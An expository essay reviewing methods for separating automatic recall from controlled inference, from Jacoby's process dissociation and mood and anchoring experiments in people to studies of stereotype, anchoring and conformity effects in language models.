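Larry Jacoby's *process dissociation* procedure, published in 1991, estimates two influences by setting them against each other. Sternberg describes a simple version. People study a list of words and then complete word beginnings, such as "cha" for "chair". In one condition they may use any word, including those on the list, and in the other they must avoid the listed words.

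A word from the list may come to mind because the person consciously remembers studying it, or because studying it left an unconscious influence. When list words are allowed, either kind of memory can produce one. When they are forbidden, the person can reject the words they consciously remember, so a list word appears only if unconscious memory produces it and conscious memory fails.

Let C be the probability that the controlled process succeeds, and A the probability that the automatic one produces the response in question. When both processes favour that response, its rate is

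agree = C + A(1 − C).

When the controlled process favours a different response, the rate is

conflict = A(1 − C).

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives C = agree − conflict, and rearranging the second gives A = conflict ÷ (1 − C). Suppose people give a biased response 90 percent of the time when the processes agree and 30 percent of the time when they conflict. Then C is 0.90 − 0.30, or 0.60, and A is 0.30 ÷ 0.40, or 0.75. On this account, the controlled process determines 60 percent of responses, and the automatic one produces the biased response in three quarters of the rest.

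In 2001 the psychologist Keith Payne applied the method to racial stereotypes. Participants briefly saw a Black or white face and then had to identify an object as a gun or a tool. After a Black face, the stereotype and the correct answer agree if the object is a gun and conflict if it is a tool. For example, participants might answer "gun" for 85 percent of guns and 25 percent of tools after a Black face, and for 80 and 20 percent after a white one. C would be 0.60 in both cases, but A would be about 0.63 after a Black face and 0.50 after a white one. Participants would be equally good at telling the objects apart after either face, but when they couldn't tell, they would be more likely to say "gun" after a Black face.

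Payne's results followed this pattern. The face affected A but not C, while a tight time limit lowered C and left A about the same. Later work supported interpreting C as control. Payne (2005), in *Conceptualizing Control in Social Cognition*, found that C correlated with people's general ability to control their attention. Automatic bias was also more likely to show up in the behaviour of people with poor attentional control.

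### Whether the two influences are independent

The equations multiply A by (1 − C), which is valid only if the automatic process is equally likely to produce the response whether or not the controlled process succeeds. Sternberg notes that this assumption is controversial. If it is false, the method still estimates C correctly, but its estimate of A applies only to cases where the controlled process fails.

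The assumption can fail for the average rates even when it holds for every question. Suppose C and A are both 0.9 for half the questions and both 0.3 for the other half. The average rates are 0.75 when the influences agree and 0.15 when they conflict. The equations then give the correct average for C, 0.60, but they give 0.15 ÷ 0.40, or about 0.38, for A, whose true average is also 0.60.

*Some Problems With the Process-Dissociation Approach to Memory* reports experimental evidence against the method's assumptions. The estimate of familiarity, a supposedly automatic influence, changed with the mix of items in the test. It also changed when participants divided their attention, which should not affect an automatic process.

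Jacoby (1998), in *Invariance in Automatic Influences of Memory*, replied with three experiments on when the assumptions hold. When the conditions encouraged people to retrieve words directly from memory, dividing their attention or changing their study time affected conscious recollection but left the automatic estimate fairly stable. The method gave paradoxical results when people instead thought of a word first and then checked whether they recognised it. The two processes are not independent in that case, because people use conscious memory only to check words that have already come to mind.

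Sternberg offers a more general defence, arguing that finding one factor that changes only C and another that changes only A, as Payne did, supports both the equations and the claim that the processes are separate. A single pair of rates cannot provide this support, because two equations with two unknowns leave nothing to test.

The equations also give the controlled process priority whenever the two conflict. If the automatic process had priority instead, the conflict rate would be A, and the agree rate would be A + C(1 − A). The same rates of 0.90 and 0.30 would then give an A of 0.30 and a C of about 0.86, so the automatic influence would look weak instead of strong.

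### Prompt evidence and stored associations

No published study appears to have used process dissociation on a language model. The closest work is *Automatic or Controlled?* (2026), which applies the distinction between automatic and controlled processing to how models respond to repeated items. It compares how well repetition effects persist under various disruptions in base and instruction-tuned models.

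The obvious way to adapt Jacoby's method is to let C stand for evidence in the prompt and A for a stored association. Suppose a prompt describes a man and a woman and asks which of them is the nurse. In one version the clues point to the woman, as the stereotype does, and in the other they point to the man. If the model names the woman 90 percent of the time in the first version and 30 percent in the second, C is again 0.60 and A is 0.75. A model with no stereotype that guessed evenly whenever it missed the clues would have an A of 0.50, so only the excess over 0.50 suggests a stored association.

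Treating the prompt's influence as controlled processing and the weights' influence as automatic processing is an assumption, because a model might draw an inference from the prompt as automatically as it recalls a fact. Copying also distorts the estimates. If the woman's name appears next to the word "nurse" in one version and the man's does in the other, a model that merely repeats the name nearest that word will have a high C without using the clues as evidence.

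The meaning of C also depends on the bias being measured. Relying on the prompt protects the model from bias in the nurse example, but may cause the bias when the prompt contains an anchor. It is also not safe to assume that the prompt takes priority over the weights, since the models that Stringli and colleagues tested kept returning to memorised physical constants after the prompt had redefined them.

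Finally, a language model may combine both influences in every answer rather than switch between two processes. Suppose the stereotype adds about 0.7 to the log-odds of naming the woman, and the clues add or subtract about 1.5. The log-odds are then about 2.2 when the influences agree and −0.8 when they conflict, giving the same rates of 90 and 30 percent.

A third version of the prompt, with no clues about who the nurse is, could distinguish these accounts. Under Jacoby's equations, C would be zero because the controlled process would have nothing to use, and the model would name the woman 75 percent of the time. If the influences add in log-odds, only the stereotype's 0.7 would remain, and the model would name her about 66 percent of the time. Running each version 1,000 times should be enough to detect the difference. Researchers should compare the rates separately for each question, since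 averaging over questions could itself create a difference.

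## How experiments on people separated recall from inference

Psychologists have also tried to separate recall from inference by changing what people believe about a cue without changing the cue. In a *source-salience manipulation*, researchers draw attention to where an influence came from and check whether it then shrinks. People who treat a cue as evidence should stop using it once they learn it is irrelevant to the question. If the cue works by bringing certain memories to mind, learning its source should change little, because the memories are still there.

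### Mood as a reminder or as evidence

In the early 1980s, psychologists had two explanations for why a bad mood might make people less satisfied with their lives. Gordon Bower held that a bad mood brings bad memories to mind (*mood-congruent recall*), so people judge their lives by an unrepresentative set. Norbert Schwarz and Gerald Clore thought that people use the mood itself as evidence, which they called *mood as information*. In their account, people asked about their lives check how they feel and may mistake a passing mood for a reaction to the question.

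*Mood, misattribution, and judgments of well-being* (1983) reports two experiments on the question, and *Mood as Information* (2003) describes how they came about. The first took place in a small, dark, soundproofed room built for hearing experiments on monkeys. The 61 students thought they were in a study of memory for sound. They listened to short piano sequences and then, while supposedly waiting for a memory test, described a happy or sad event from their lives in detail. Afterwards they rated how satisfied they were with their lives.

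Beforehand, the experimenters told some students that the room had made earlier participants feel tense and depressed, told others that it had made people feel elated, and told a control group nothing. If recall causes the effect, remembering a sad event should lower satisfaction whatever people have heard about the room. The design favoured the recall explanation, because the students had just spent several minutes remembering something sad or happy.

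If people use mood as evidence, what they have heard about the room should matter. Sad students who can blame the room should discount their sadness as evidence about their lives. Those told that the room cheers people up should treat their sadness as especially strong evidence, an effect psychologists call augmentation. Both effects appeared among the sad students, but what the happy students had heard about the room made no such difference.

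In the second experiment, an interviewer telephoned 84 people, pretending to call from out of town. The interviewer made some calls on the first two sunny days of spring after a long grey period, and others several days into a new spell of rain. In one version, the interviewer did not mention the weather. In another, the interviewer asked in passing, "By the way, how's the weather down there?" In a third, the interviewer said the study was about how the weather affects mood.

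People rated their satisfaction with life higher on sunny days than on rainy ones, unless the interviewer mentioned the weather. Even a passing mention made the difference disappear, mainly because ratings on rainy days went up.

Recall alone does not predict this result. If rain had lowered satisfaction only by bringing bad memories to mind, it should have lowered satisfaction just as much after people were asked about the weather, because the question doesn't erase those memories.

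The manipulation made a difference only for people in sad moods. Schwarz and Clore originally suggested that this was because people usually feel mildly good, so they look for an explanation when they feel bad. On that view, an unexplained bad mood should distract people from other tasks. But in later experiments, sad people examined arguments more carefully than happy people did, so Schwarz and Clore revised this part of their theory.

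### Does the weather affect satisfaction at all?

The difference between sunny and rainy days was 1.7 points on a ten-point scale. *Rain & Happiness* (Simonsohn, 2015) calls this enormous and points out that people who married in the past year differ from people who lost a spouse by only about 1.5 points. The study was also small, with about 14 people in each of six conditions. Simonsohn puts the standard deviation at about 1.69, so the standard error of a difference between two conditions is about 0.64 points. A study of that size would usually miss a true difference of one point and would overestimate most of the effects it did detect.

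Much larger surveys did not find this effect. One analysis matched weather records to about 90,000 responses from Australian households and found an effect of almost exactly zero. Another, by Richard Lucas and Nicole Lawless, covered a million people in the United States and found no effect, even on days that were unusually sunny or cloudy for the season.

Schwarz and Clore had chosen days when they expected the weather to affect mood strongly, so the surveys might have missed an effect that occurs only on such days. But Simonsohn notes that the original result came from people being unhappier on the rainy days, not from the first sunny days of spring. The rainy days came several days into a rainy spell, so they resembled the days just before them.

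The surveys do not refute mood as information, as Simonsohn also says. They did not measure mood, and the theory is about how people use a mood they already have. If ordinary weather barely changes how people feel, it gives them nothing to discount. Yap and colleagues (2017) examined mood more directly in nine studies and found much weaker effects on life satisfaction than the 1983 experiments suggested.

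A weak effect makes the dissociation harder to test. To show that a warning removes an effect, researchers need to test an interaction contrast. Detecting complete removal takes about four times as many people as detecting the effect itself, because there are twice as many conditions and each needs about twice as many people.

### The ease of remembering

People tend to judge something as common if examples of it come to mind easily, which Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman named the availability heuristic. In one of their experiments, people heard a list of 19 famous men and 20 less famous women and then said that it contained more men. They also recalled about 50 percent more of the famous names than of the others. *Ease of Retrieval as Information* (Schwarz, Bless and colleagues, 1991) pointed out that this result has two possible explanations. People may have inferred that there were more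 men from how easily the men's names came to mind, or they may have judged by the names they recalled, most of which were men's.

To separate the effect of what people recall from the effect of how easily they recall it, the researchers designed a task in which the two would support opposite conclusions. They asked 40 students to describe either six or twelve occasions on which they had behaved either assertively or unassertively. In earlier trials, most people could easily think of eight or nine examples but found it very difficult to get past ten. Twelve examples of assertive behaviour are better evidence of an assertive character than six, but someone who struggles to find twelve may conclude that they can't be very assertive.

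Students who described six examples of their own assertive behavior rated their assertiveness at 6.3 out of 10 on average, and those who described twelve rated it at 5.2. The pattern reversed for unassertive examples, where students rated their assertiveness at 5.2 after describing six and 6.2 after describing twelve. This interaction between the type and number of examples fell just short of statistical significance, but it was significant in a second experiment with 158 students.

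The researchers had two judges rate the last two examples from some of the participants, and those from the longer lists were, if anything, more extreme. This is evidence against the objection that people who have to give twelve examples run out of good ones and end with weak ones that dilute the rest.

A third experiment gave 78 students another explanation for how easy or hard it was to recall examples. The students listened to meditation music while they wrote. Some were told that the music helps people remember times when they were assertive, and others that it helps people remember times when they were insecure. If the music supposedly helped with memories of being assertive, students who easily produced six assertive examples could attribute the ease to it. If it supposedly helped with memories of being insecure, students who struggled to find twelve assertive examples could attribute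 the difficulty to it. The table gives the average ratings of assertiveness on a nine-point scale.

| Examples recalled | Music does not explain the ease or difficulty | Music explains it |
|---|---|---|
| Six assertive | 5.6 | 3.9 |
| Twelve assertive | 4.5 | 4.8 |
| Six unassertive | 3.1 | 5.1 |
| Twelve unassertive | 4.4 | 4.0 |

When the music could not explain their experience, students again rated themselves as more assertive after recalling six examples of assertive behavior than after recalling twelve. When the music could explain it, they rated themselves as more assertive after recalling twelve. They seem to have stopped drawing conclusions from the difficulty and relied instead on how much they had remembered. A weakness is that the students in this experiment did not report finding twelve examples significantly harder to recall than six.

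In the second experiment, the researchers told some students that most people find the task easy and told others that most find it hard. They expected this to change how much weight students gave their own difficulty, but it had no clear effect. Schwarz and colleagues suggest that students may not have cared how others had done, and that the message may even have drawn more attention to their own experience. So if a message fails to reduce a bias, this does not show that recall causes the bias, because the message may just have been unconvincing or irrelevant.

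Other researchers changed how difficult recall felt without changing what people recalled. Sabine Stepper and Fritz Strack asked everyone for five examples of assertive behaviour and had some people contract their brow muscles, which produces a feeling of effort. Schwarz and Clore describe how those people rated themselves as less assertive. The number of examples was the same for everyone, so it cannot explain the difference.

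### Later evidence on ease of recall

Weingarten and Hutchinson (2017), in *Does Ease Mediate the Ease-of-Retrieval Effect?*, combined 582 results from 263 studies that compared short and long lists of examples. When people made a judgment directly about what they had recalled, the average correlation between list length and the judgment was 0.25 in the direction the ease theory predicts. Correcting for publication bias, the tendency of journals to publish successful studies and leave out failures, lowered the correlation to between 0.16 and 0.19.

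Many studies had also asked people how easy the task was, and Weingarten and Hutchinson used these ratings to estimate how much of the effect comes from the feeling of ease. The part explained by the ratings and the remainder were about equal, at 0.11 each. The remainder may come, for example, from people in the long-list condition thinking of more counterexamples. Errors in measuring ease could distort this division, and under plausible assumptions the part explained by ease was smaller than the remainder.

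Replication Index's *Why Are Ease of Retrieval Effects so Hard to Replicate?* (2021) is harsher, arguing that the corrections were too weak and that publication bias can fully explain 200 significant results. Groncki, Beaudry and Sauer, in *Investigating the ease-of-retrieval effect in an eyewitness context*, repeated the assertiveness study with 661 people. Participants found the longer list harder, but the effect on their ratings did not appear. That sample is more than 16 times the size of the one in the first experiment, so the original effect is probably much smaller than it looked, if it exists. The logic of the design still holds, because it does not depend on whether this effect is real.

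### Anchors as reminders or as hints

Anchoring led to a similar dispute. Suppose someone has to say whether a river is longer or shorter than 3,000 kilometres and then estimate its length. Strack and Mussweiler argue in *Explaining the Enigmatic Anchoring Effect* that the comparison makes some knowledge easier to recall, a theory called *selective accessibility*. People consider whether the river could be 3,000 kilometres long and think of facts that fit, such as the number of countries it crosses. Those facts are still on their minds when they estimate the length, so their estimate is too high.

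The rival view is that people treat the number as a hint. If so, declaring it random should weaken its effect. In the best-known experiment of this kind, from 1974, Tversky and Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune in front of participants, rigged to stop at 10 or 65. Participants said whether the percentage of United Nations members that were African was higher or lower than that number, and then estimated the percentage. The median estimates were 25 and 45, which gives an anchoring index of 20 ÷ 55, or about 0.36. If people believed the wheel was fair, they had no reason to treat its number as a hint.

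Later results with random numbers are less impressive. In a 2003 study, Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec found that an arbitrary number affected how much people would pay for ordinary goods. Collins's *Replicating anchoring effects* cites a replication by Drew Fudenberg, David Levine and Zacharias Maniadis, who found very weak anchoring for such goods and none for lotteries.

*Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects* combines 2,601 results. In the 1,280 comparisons of high and low anchors, estimates differed by an average of 0.825 standard deviations, a large effect that remained large after corrections for publication bias. But random anchors had smaller effects or none, as did numbers that people saw without comparing them with the answer.

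This suggests that the hint explains much of ordinary anchoring, but it isn't conclusive, because studies with random anchors may also differ from the others in their questions or participants. A better test keeps the question and the number the same and changes only what people hear about where the number came from.

Any effect the number still has after such a message doesn't have to come from recall. Some people may not believe that the number is random. The number may also change how people use the scale, so that 1,000 kilometres seems short after they have just considered 3,000. Shane Frederick and Daniel Mochon proposed this second explanation, which doesn't require the number to bring new memories to mind or to be taken as a hint.

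Researchers have therefore tested more directly which knowledge people recall. In one experiment from *The use of category and exemplar knowledge*, people compared the average price of a German car with a high or low figure, then recognised words as quickly as they could. They recognised the names of expensive cars faster after the high figure, and the names of cheap cars faster after the low one. This was some of the most direct evidence for selective accessibility because it did not rely on people's estimates.

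In *Failures to replicate a key result of the selective accessibility theory*, Harris, Blower and colleagues (2019) ran four experiments with a test from the earlier research and a fifth with a different method. None showed that the anchor had made matching knowledge easier to recall. Harris and colleagues also question whether some earlier tests of the theory were sound. In *Anchoring does not activate examples associated with the anchor value*, people compared something with an anchor and then gave an example from the same category. The anchor did not make them more likely to give examples that matched it.

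Some evidence still favours the theory. If a comparison works by bringing facts to mind, it should have no extra effect when the estimate would have brought up the same facts anyway. Bahník and Strack (2016) found this pattern in *Overlap of accessible information undermines the anchoring effect*. But the theory also says that anchors make matching knowledge easier to recall, and the experiments that tested this most directly did not find it.

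### Discounting or correction

Source-salience manipulations can't fully separate recall from inference, because drawing people's attention to the source can also remove an effect that comes from recall. In priming experiments, people see words or ideas that later come to mind more easily and affect how they interpret an ambiguous description. Schwarz and colleagues cite a study in which this effect disappeared when researchers subtly reminded people of the earlier task. The ideas presumably still came to mind, but people no longer trusted them.

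The telephone study therefore has two explanations. Under *discounting*, people stop treating their mood as evidence, and bad memories need not be involved. Under *correction*, the rain brings bad memories to mind and lowers people's opinion of their lives. The question about the weather makes them suspect this, so they raise their rating to compensate. Either process could produce the same final rating.

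The augmentation effect is inconclusive because it can be explained in two ways. A sad person in a supposedly cheerful room may take their sadness as strong evidence that their life is bad. They may also assume the room has inflated their life rating and lower it to compensate.

Students in the music experiment seem to have corrected for how easy recall was. If they had ignored the ease and judged only by their examples, those who recalled six assertive examples should have rated themselves as more assertive than those who recalled six unassertive ones. When the music explained the ease, the group with assertive examples instead rated themselves as less assertive, at 3.9 against 5.1. Schwarz and colleagues suggest that students distrusted examples that had come to mind only because of the music. Students may also have overcorrected, adjusting their ratings by more than the ease had changed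 them. With nine or ten students in each group, the difference could also be due to chance.

In their meta-analysis, Weingarten and Hutchinson looked separately at conditions designed to weaken or reverse the ease effect, for instance by giving people another explanation for the difficulty. The part of the effect that runs through ease fell from 0.11 to 0.04 but did not disappear, while the rest changed from 0.11 to −0.21. They conclude that these manipulations worked mainly by adding an influence in the opposite direction. That influence could be correction, or people may have started to count their examples, as they might after discounting the ease.

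### Conditions that separate the two

Suppose people estimate 30 without an anchor, 40 after a high anchor, and 30 again when the high anchor comes with a warning. Discounting and correction both fit these results, but they predict different outcomes in other conditions.

| Added condition | If the warning stops an inference | If people correct an answer that recall has shaped |
|---|---|---|
| Warning about a high number that has no effect by itself | Estimate stays at 30 | Estimate falls below 30 |
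| Warning about the anchor, under time pressure | Estimate stays near 30 | Estimate moves back towards 40 |
| People list what comes to mind after the warning | Thoughts resemble those without an anchor | Thoughts still fit a high answer |

Warning people about a harmless number is useful because people correct for the influence they think a number has had. If they believe it raised their estimate, they will lower the estimate even when the number had no effect. Researchers first need to find a number and confirm that it is harmless. A number in unrelated units might work, since *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects* reports weaker anchoring when the number measures something other than the answer.

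Time pressure is a less reliable test. Correction is an extra step after the first answer comes to mind, so hurried people are more likely to skip it. But they may also have no time to consider where a number came from, in which case discounting would fail too.

Asking people to list their thoughts is the most direct test of what comes to mind, but the request may itself prompt recall. Measuring how quickly people recognise relevant words avoids that problem. With either method, researchers should first show that the anchor changes what comes to mind when there is no warning, which Harris and colleagues could not do.

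The wording of the warning also matters. Telling people "this number is random" removes a reason to use the number, while telling them "this number may bias you" prompts them to correct for it. The same distinction applies to warnings in a language model's prompt. The telephone study made a similar comparison. A casual question about the weather and a statement that the study was about weather and mood both removed the effect, although the question was less likely to prompt deliberate correction. This favours discounting over deliberate correction, but only weakly, because each condition had about 14 people.

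Researchers can also change what the cue implies instead of warning people about it. Leonard Martin and colleagues asked people how well a sad story had succeeded in making them sad. People in a happy mood judged the story less successful. Happy memories should, if anything, have made them more generous, and they had no obvious reason to correct for their mood because nobody had warned them about it. Schwarz and Clore explain that people took their good mood as a sign that they had enjoyed the story, which counts against a story meant to make them sad.

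## Model experiments that change what can be recalled

Psychologists can rarely be sure what a participant already knows. Researchers who test language models have more control, because they can ask about invented things, for which the model should have no stored answer. They can also name a famous experiment in the prompt or leave the name out. If a bias comes from recall, changing what the model can recall should change the bias.

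### Famous experiments with invented content

Bose combined both methods in PsyAgentBench, a set of classic psychology experiments adapted for language models. Some prompts named the experiment, for example by telling the model that it was taking part in a replication of the Asch conformity experiment, while others presented the same task as routine. Prompts used either the textbook task or invented content with the same structure, such as strings of symbols instead of Asch's lines, or made-up commodities instead of real quantities. Bose also varied the persona, using one sentence to describe the model as warm and cooperative or as sceptical and independent-minded, or omitting the sentence.

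Crossing these factors gives twelve conditions per experiment. The released data contain 41,904 trials, including those from two experiments that Bose left out of the main results because they did not transfer well to language models. The table shows results from four of the other experiments for gpt-oss-120B, an open model from OpenAI, without a persona.

| Measure | Textbook, unnamed | Textbook, named | Invented, unnamed | Invented, named |
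|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conformity (% following the group) | 0.0 | 83.3 | 0.0 | 39.2 |
| Anchoring (median index) | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.95 | 1.01 |
| Framing effect (percentage points) | 2.0 | 61.9 | 1.9 | 78.7 |
| Sunk-cost effect (percentage points) | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

In the conformity task, five scripted participants gave the same wrong answer before the model replied. The model followed them only when the prompt named the experiment. In some replies it stated the correct answer and then went along with the group, so it had not misread the lines. Naming the experiment had a smaller effect on invented content, which suggests that the task's familiarity contributed to the effect. But memorised results about lines can't directly explain why the model followed the group in 39.2 percent of trials with strings of symbols.

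Anchoring depended on the content. The anchoring index was zero for known facts and close to 1 for invented quantities, regardless of the label or persona.

Framing experiments offer a choice between a sure outcome and a gamble, and describe the same outcomes as either gains or losses. The framing effect is the drop in the share of sure choices when the wording changes from gains to losses. If gpt-oss-120B were only reproducing the textbook result, the effect should have been largest on the textbook scenario, but it was larger on the invented one. The near-zero effects without the name are harder to interpret because the model chose the sure option almost every time under both wordings, so a ceiling effect could have hidden a weak influence of the wording.

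The sunk-cost effect is a greater willingness to continue a failing project after investing in it. It did not appear under any condition, apart from differences of up to 1.9 points that Bose attributes to noise. The model's training text almost certainly covered this effect too, so naming an experiment does not make the model reproduce every textbook result. However, the model was told in the prompts that continuing had poor prospects, which may have made the right choice too obvious.

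The personas make the conformity results harder to explain. Without a persona, Llama 3.3 70B hardly ever followed the group, even when the prompt named the experiment. With the warm persona and the experiment named, it followed the group in 46.2 percent of textbook trials but only 3.8 percent of invented ones. For gpt-oss-120B, the figures were 96.7 and 85.8 percent. Llama's result looks like recall of a particular experiment, while gpt-oss-120B seems to have applied something more general. But the warm persona "values group harmony highly", which is close to an instruction to conform. The two versions also differed in difficulty for the Llama models, which had error rates of up to 10 percent on the symbols even without a group.

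Bose ran every experiment except the conformity one only on gpt-oss-120B. Each version of an experiment used a single scenario, so the larger framing effect on invented content could come from a quirk of that scenario.

### An interaction at the floor

Naming the experiment raised conformity by 83.3 percentage points on textbook content and 39.2 points on invented content. The interaction contrast is the difference between these increases, 44.1 points. Conformity was 0 percent on both kinds of content when the experiment was not named, but with 120 trials per condition the true rates could be as high as about 3 percent. The next table shows how much the contrast depends on these rates.

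| True unnamed rate, textbook | True unnamed rate, invented | Contrast in percentage points | Contrast in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 2% | 45.9 | 4.4 |
| 1% | 1% | 44.1 | 2.0 |
| 2% | 0.2% | 42.3 | −0.3 |

The contrast hardly changes in percentage points, but in log-odds it could be very large or slightly negative, and the experiment cannot show which. It is safer to compare the two named conditions directly, because both are well away from the floor. Their 95 percent confidence intervals, 75.6 to 88.9 and 30.9 to 48.1, do not overlap.

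A fifth experiment produced an interaction that does not have this problem. The model had to divide points between members of trivial groups and often refused. When the prompt named the study, refusals rose from 14.4 to 23.8 percent for the textbook groups, named after the painters Klee and Kandinsky, but fell from 19.4 to 10.0 percent for invented groups assigned by a coin flip. The two changes differ by 18.8 percentage points, with a standard error of about 6 if the trials are independent. Because they go in opposite directions, no monotonic change of scale can remove the interaction.

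The refusals also show that invented content affects whether the model answers, as well as what it can recall. Bose suggests that naming the study made it clearer that dividing points between fictional groups was a harmless exercise. Favouritism can be measured only in trials where the model agreed to answer, and the share of such trials differs between conditions.

### Confidence rather than accuracy

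Bose compared well-known facts with quantities that no model could know, but most real questions fall in between. Owusu and Feldman (2026), in *Anchoring Depends on Confidence and Post-Training in Language Models*, tested six small Llama and Qwen models on 50 factual questions with nine possible answers each. They asked the questions with and without a sentence about a slot machine stopping on a high or low number.

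They measured confidence as the probability of the model's top answer without an anchor, and anchoring as the share of probability that moved between answers when they added the anchor. Each additional standard deviation of confidence predicted about 0.04 less movement. Once they accounted for confidence, accuracy made no detectable difference. For example, one question asks how old Gandhi was when he died. A model that gives the wrong answer, 72, a probability close to 1 should shift about as little when anchored as one that gives the right answer, 78, the same probability.

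Researchers who want questions with a strong stored answer should therefore select them by the model's confidence, because selecting by correctness would include lucky guesses and leave out wrong answers that the model gives with high confidence.

As with Bose's known facts, the same change in log-odds shifts the probability less when the anchor's answer starts out unlikely, so the result does not show that a confident model responds differently to the anchor. Repeating the analysis in log-odds would show how much of the relationship remains.

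The measure also counts movement in either direction. In the two instruction-tuned models, low anchors pulled the average estimate down on only 50 and 64 percent of questions, while high anchors pulled it up on 78 and 86 percent. Some of the apparent anchoring by low numbers may therefore be instability. When Owusu and Feldman pooled the models of each type, the link with confidence was stronger in instruction-tuned models than in base models, but this is partly because the two base models' confidence scales differ.

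### Familiar names without recalled answers

Confidence varies naturally between questions, so confident answers may differ from uncertain ones in other ways. In *MemoReason*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026) changed familiarity directly. They took 100 Wikipedia introductions on famous topics and wrote twelve questions about each. They made ten versions of each document with fictitious names, numbers and dates, keeping the structure and required reasoning the same. For example, if a document gave a total and its parts, the new numbers still had to add up.

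All nine models did worse on the fictitious versions. On reasoning questions whose answers changed with the names and numbers, accuracy fell by 6.5 to 8.1 percentage points. Only 1.0 to 3.2 percent of the wrong answers to these questions matched the original answer, so few of the errors seem to come from models ignoring the new document and recalling the original answer.

Fictitious names might have kept the models from recalling the original facts, so the researchers tested four models with the real names kept and only the numbers and dates replaced. Even then, only about 2 to 3 percent of the wrong answers matched the original. Familiarity seems to help models work with a document, usually without supplying the final answer. The models could also have fallen back on memory with the real documents, where a recalled fact would have been correct.

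If the benefit came from repeated exposure, replacing a document's names with fictitious ones might reduce accuracy more when the original names were more common. In the one model tested this way, OLMo-3-7B-Think, the correlation between the original names' average frequency in the training data and the drop in accuracy was −0.103 (95 percent interval −0.252 to 0.028), so there was no clear relationship. Average frequency may be too crude a measure, because a model can see a name often without learning the facts in a particular document.

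A model may show a stronger bias on invented content because it has no stored answer to recall, but it may also be slightly worse at using unfamiliar material. Researchers can check for the second effect with questions that use the same invented content but contain no biasing cue.

### Stored ratings and comparisons in the prompt

Another approach is to keep the question the same but give the model something to compare its answer with. In *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, Marks and Vollberg (2026) asked models how good or bad it would feel to win or lose between £0.20 and £12, on a scale from −50 to +50. The models rated the amounts under three conditions: each in a separate prompt, one after another with their earlier ratings in view, or all together.

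Marks and Vollberg fitted curves in which the strength of the feeling is proportional to the amount raised to a power, ρ. Ten times the money produces ten times the rating if ρ is 1, but only about 1.6 times the rating if ρ is 0.2. For the two models that completed all three conditions, the average ρ was about 0.16 to 0.20 when they rated amounts separately, 0.34 to 0.56 with earlier ratings in view, and 0.87 to 0.98 when they rated everything together. A second experiment, about share prices, showed the same progression.

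Marks and Vollberg suggest that the models rely on general associations between money and feelings when they rate an amount alone, and compare amounts when the prompt includes others. That would be a shift from recall towards use of the prompt. But the models may have kept the same associations and only changed how they used the scale. A model that rates £1 at 40 has little room left for £12, and having both amounts in the prompt lets it spread the ratings out. Rating everything together also changes the format of the answer, but this can't explain the smaller change when the models rated amounts one at a time with earlier ratings in the prompt.

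### Stereotypes when the prompt contains no answer

The *BBQ* benchmark (Parrish, Chen and colleagues, 2021) uses 58,492 multiple-choice questions about social stereotypes to separate stored associations from evidence in the prompt. In one example, a 78-year-old and a 22-year-old organise a book club meeting, and the question is who was forgetful. The *ambiguous* version contains no evidence, so the correct answer is "unknown". The *disambiguated* version adds that the 22-year-old could not remember some members' names.

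Each story also comes with the opposite question, in this case who was not forgetful. A model that names the older person in answer to both questions tends to choose that person regardless of the question. One that names the older person as forgetful and the younger as not forgetful is following the stereotype.

Parrish and colleagues found that the models of the time often gave stereotyped answers to ambiguous questions. The models were more accurate when the prompt included evidence, but they still did up to 3.4 percentage points better when the correct answer fitted the stereotype than when it went against it. The gap widened to more than 5 points on questions about gender in most models.

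The disambiguated questions approximate the two conditions that process dissociation needs, because the evidence agrees with the stereotype in some questions and conflicts with it in others. Suppose a model answers 90 percent of the first kind correctly and 86 percent of the second, and every mistake names the other person. It then gives the stereotyped answer to 90 percent of the first kind and 14 percent of the second. C, the influence of the evidence, is 0.76, and A, the influence of the stereotype, is 0.14 ÷ 0.24, or about 0.58, compared with 0.50 for a model with no stereotype. Real results are harder to analyze this way because the model can also wrongly answer "unknown".

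That third option can hide a bias. *Evaluating the Effect of Retrieval Augmentation on Social Biases* (2025) points out that a model that always answers "unknown" looks unbiased on ambiguous questions, and the problem shows only on disambiguated ones. *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs* (2026) removes the option, so the model has to choose one of the two people. This reveals preferences that "unknown" would conceal, but it also forces a model to guess when it would otherwise have declined.

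Cheng, Griffiths and Snell (2026), in *Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models by Inferring Prior Distributions*, kept all three options and used the models' probabilities to estimate a *prior*, the probabilities a model would assign without any evidence. Their equation for each question is

observed log-odds = prior log-odds + evidence in the prompt + noise.

For ambiguous questions, the evidence is assumed to favour no answer, so the estimated prior is the average of the observed log-odds, pulled slightly towards equal probabilities.

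This separates cases that a single bias score would group together. Gemma 3 4B had similar bias scores for disability and religion. On disability, it rarely favoured "unknown" and gave substantial probability to both people, which is mainly overconfidence. On religion, it usually declined to guess, putting most of its probability on "unknown", but the rest leaned towards the stereotype.

The estimated prior is a summary of the model's answers, as Cheng and colleagues acknowledge, and does not have to match anything stored in the weights. The assumption about evidence is also debatable. Mentioning two people's ages in a story and then asking who was forgetful may suggest that age matters. A model that answers on that basis would be inferring what the writer wants, though it would still need to have learned the stereotype. The method would count this inference as part of the prior.

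Even irrelevant context can change the result. In *Failure of contextual invariance in large language models*, Kumar, Flint and colleagues (2026) asked five models to choose "he" or "she" for people in 360 sentences, such as a mechanic who tells a customer about a finished repair. Without any other text, the choices of four models correlated with how feminine people consider each role. The researchers then added a sentence in which a pronoun referred to the other person, such as the customer. The correlations mostly disappeared, and the pronoun in the added sentence became the best predictor of the choice for most models. Unrelated sentences without pronouns had a smaller effect overall.

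Copying the pronoun explains part of this. But a statistical test found that a uniform strategy, such as repeating the pronoun, could not account for the pattern in 19 to 52 percent of sentence pairs, depending on the model. The test does not identify what the models did instead, and its results depended on the order of the options. In gpt-oss-20B, it flagged more than a quarter of the pairs when "he" came first and only 3 percent when "she" did. A stereotype measured with one isolated sentence may therefore be a poor predictor of what the same model will do in a longer text.

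### Scripts that survive new content

Invented content prevents a model from repeating a memorised answer, but the model may still have learned how a kind of experiment is supposed to turn out. Someone who has read that people tend to choose the sure option when the wording describes gains and the gamble when it describes losses could reproduce that pattern in a story about a fictional delivery company. A model could do the same with an abstract *script*, and Bose considers this a possible reason for the larger framing effect on invented content. The model may be more likely to follow the script when there is no textbook scenario to bring up a particular memorised answer.

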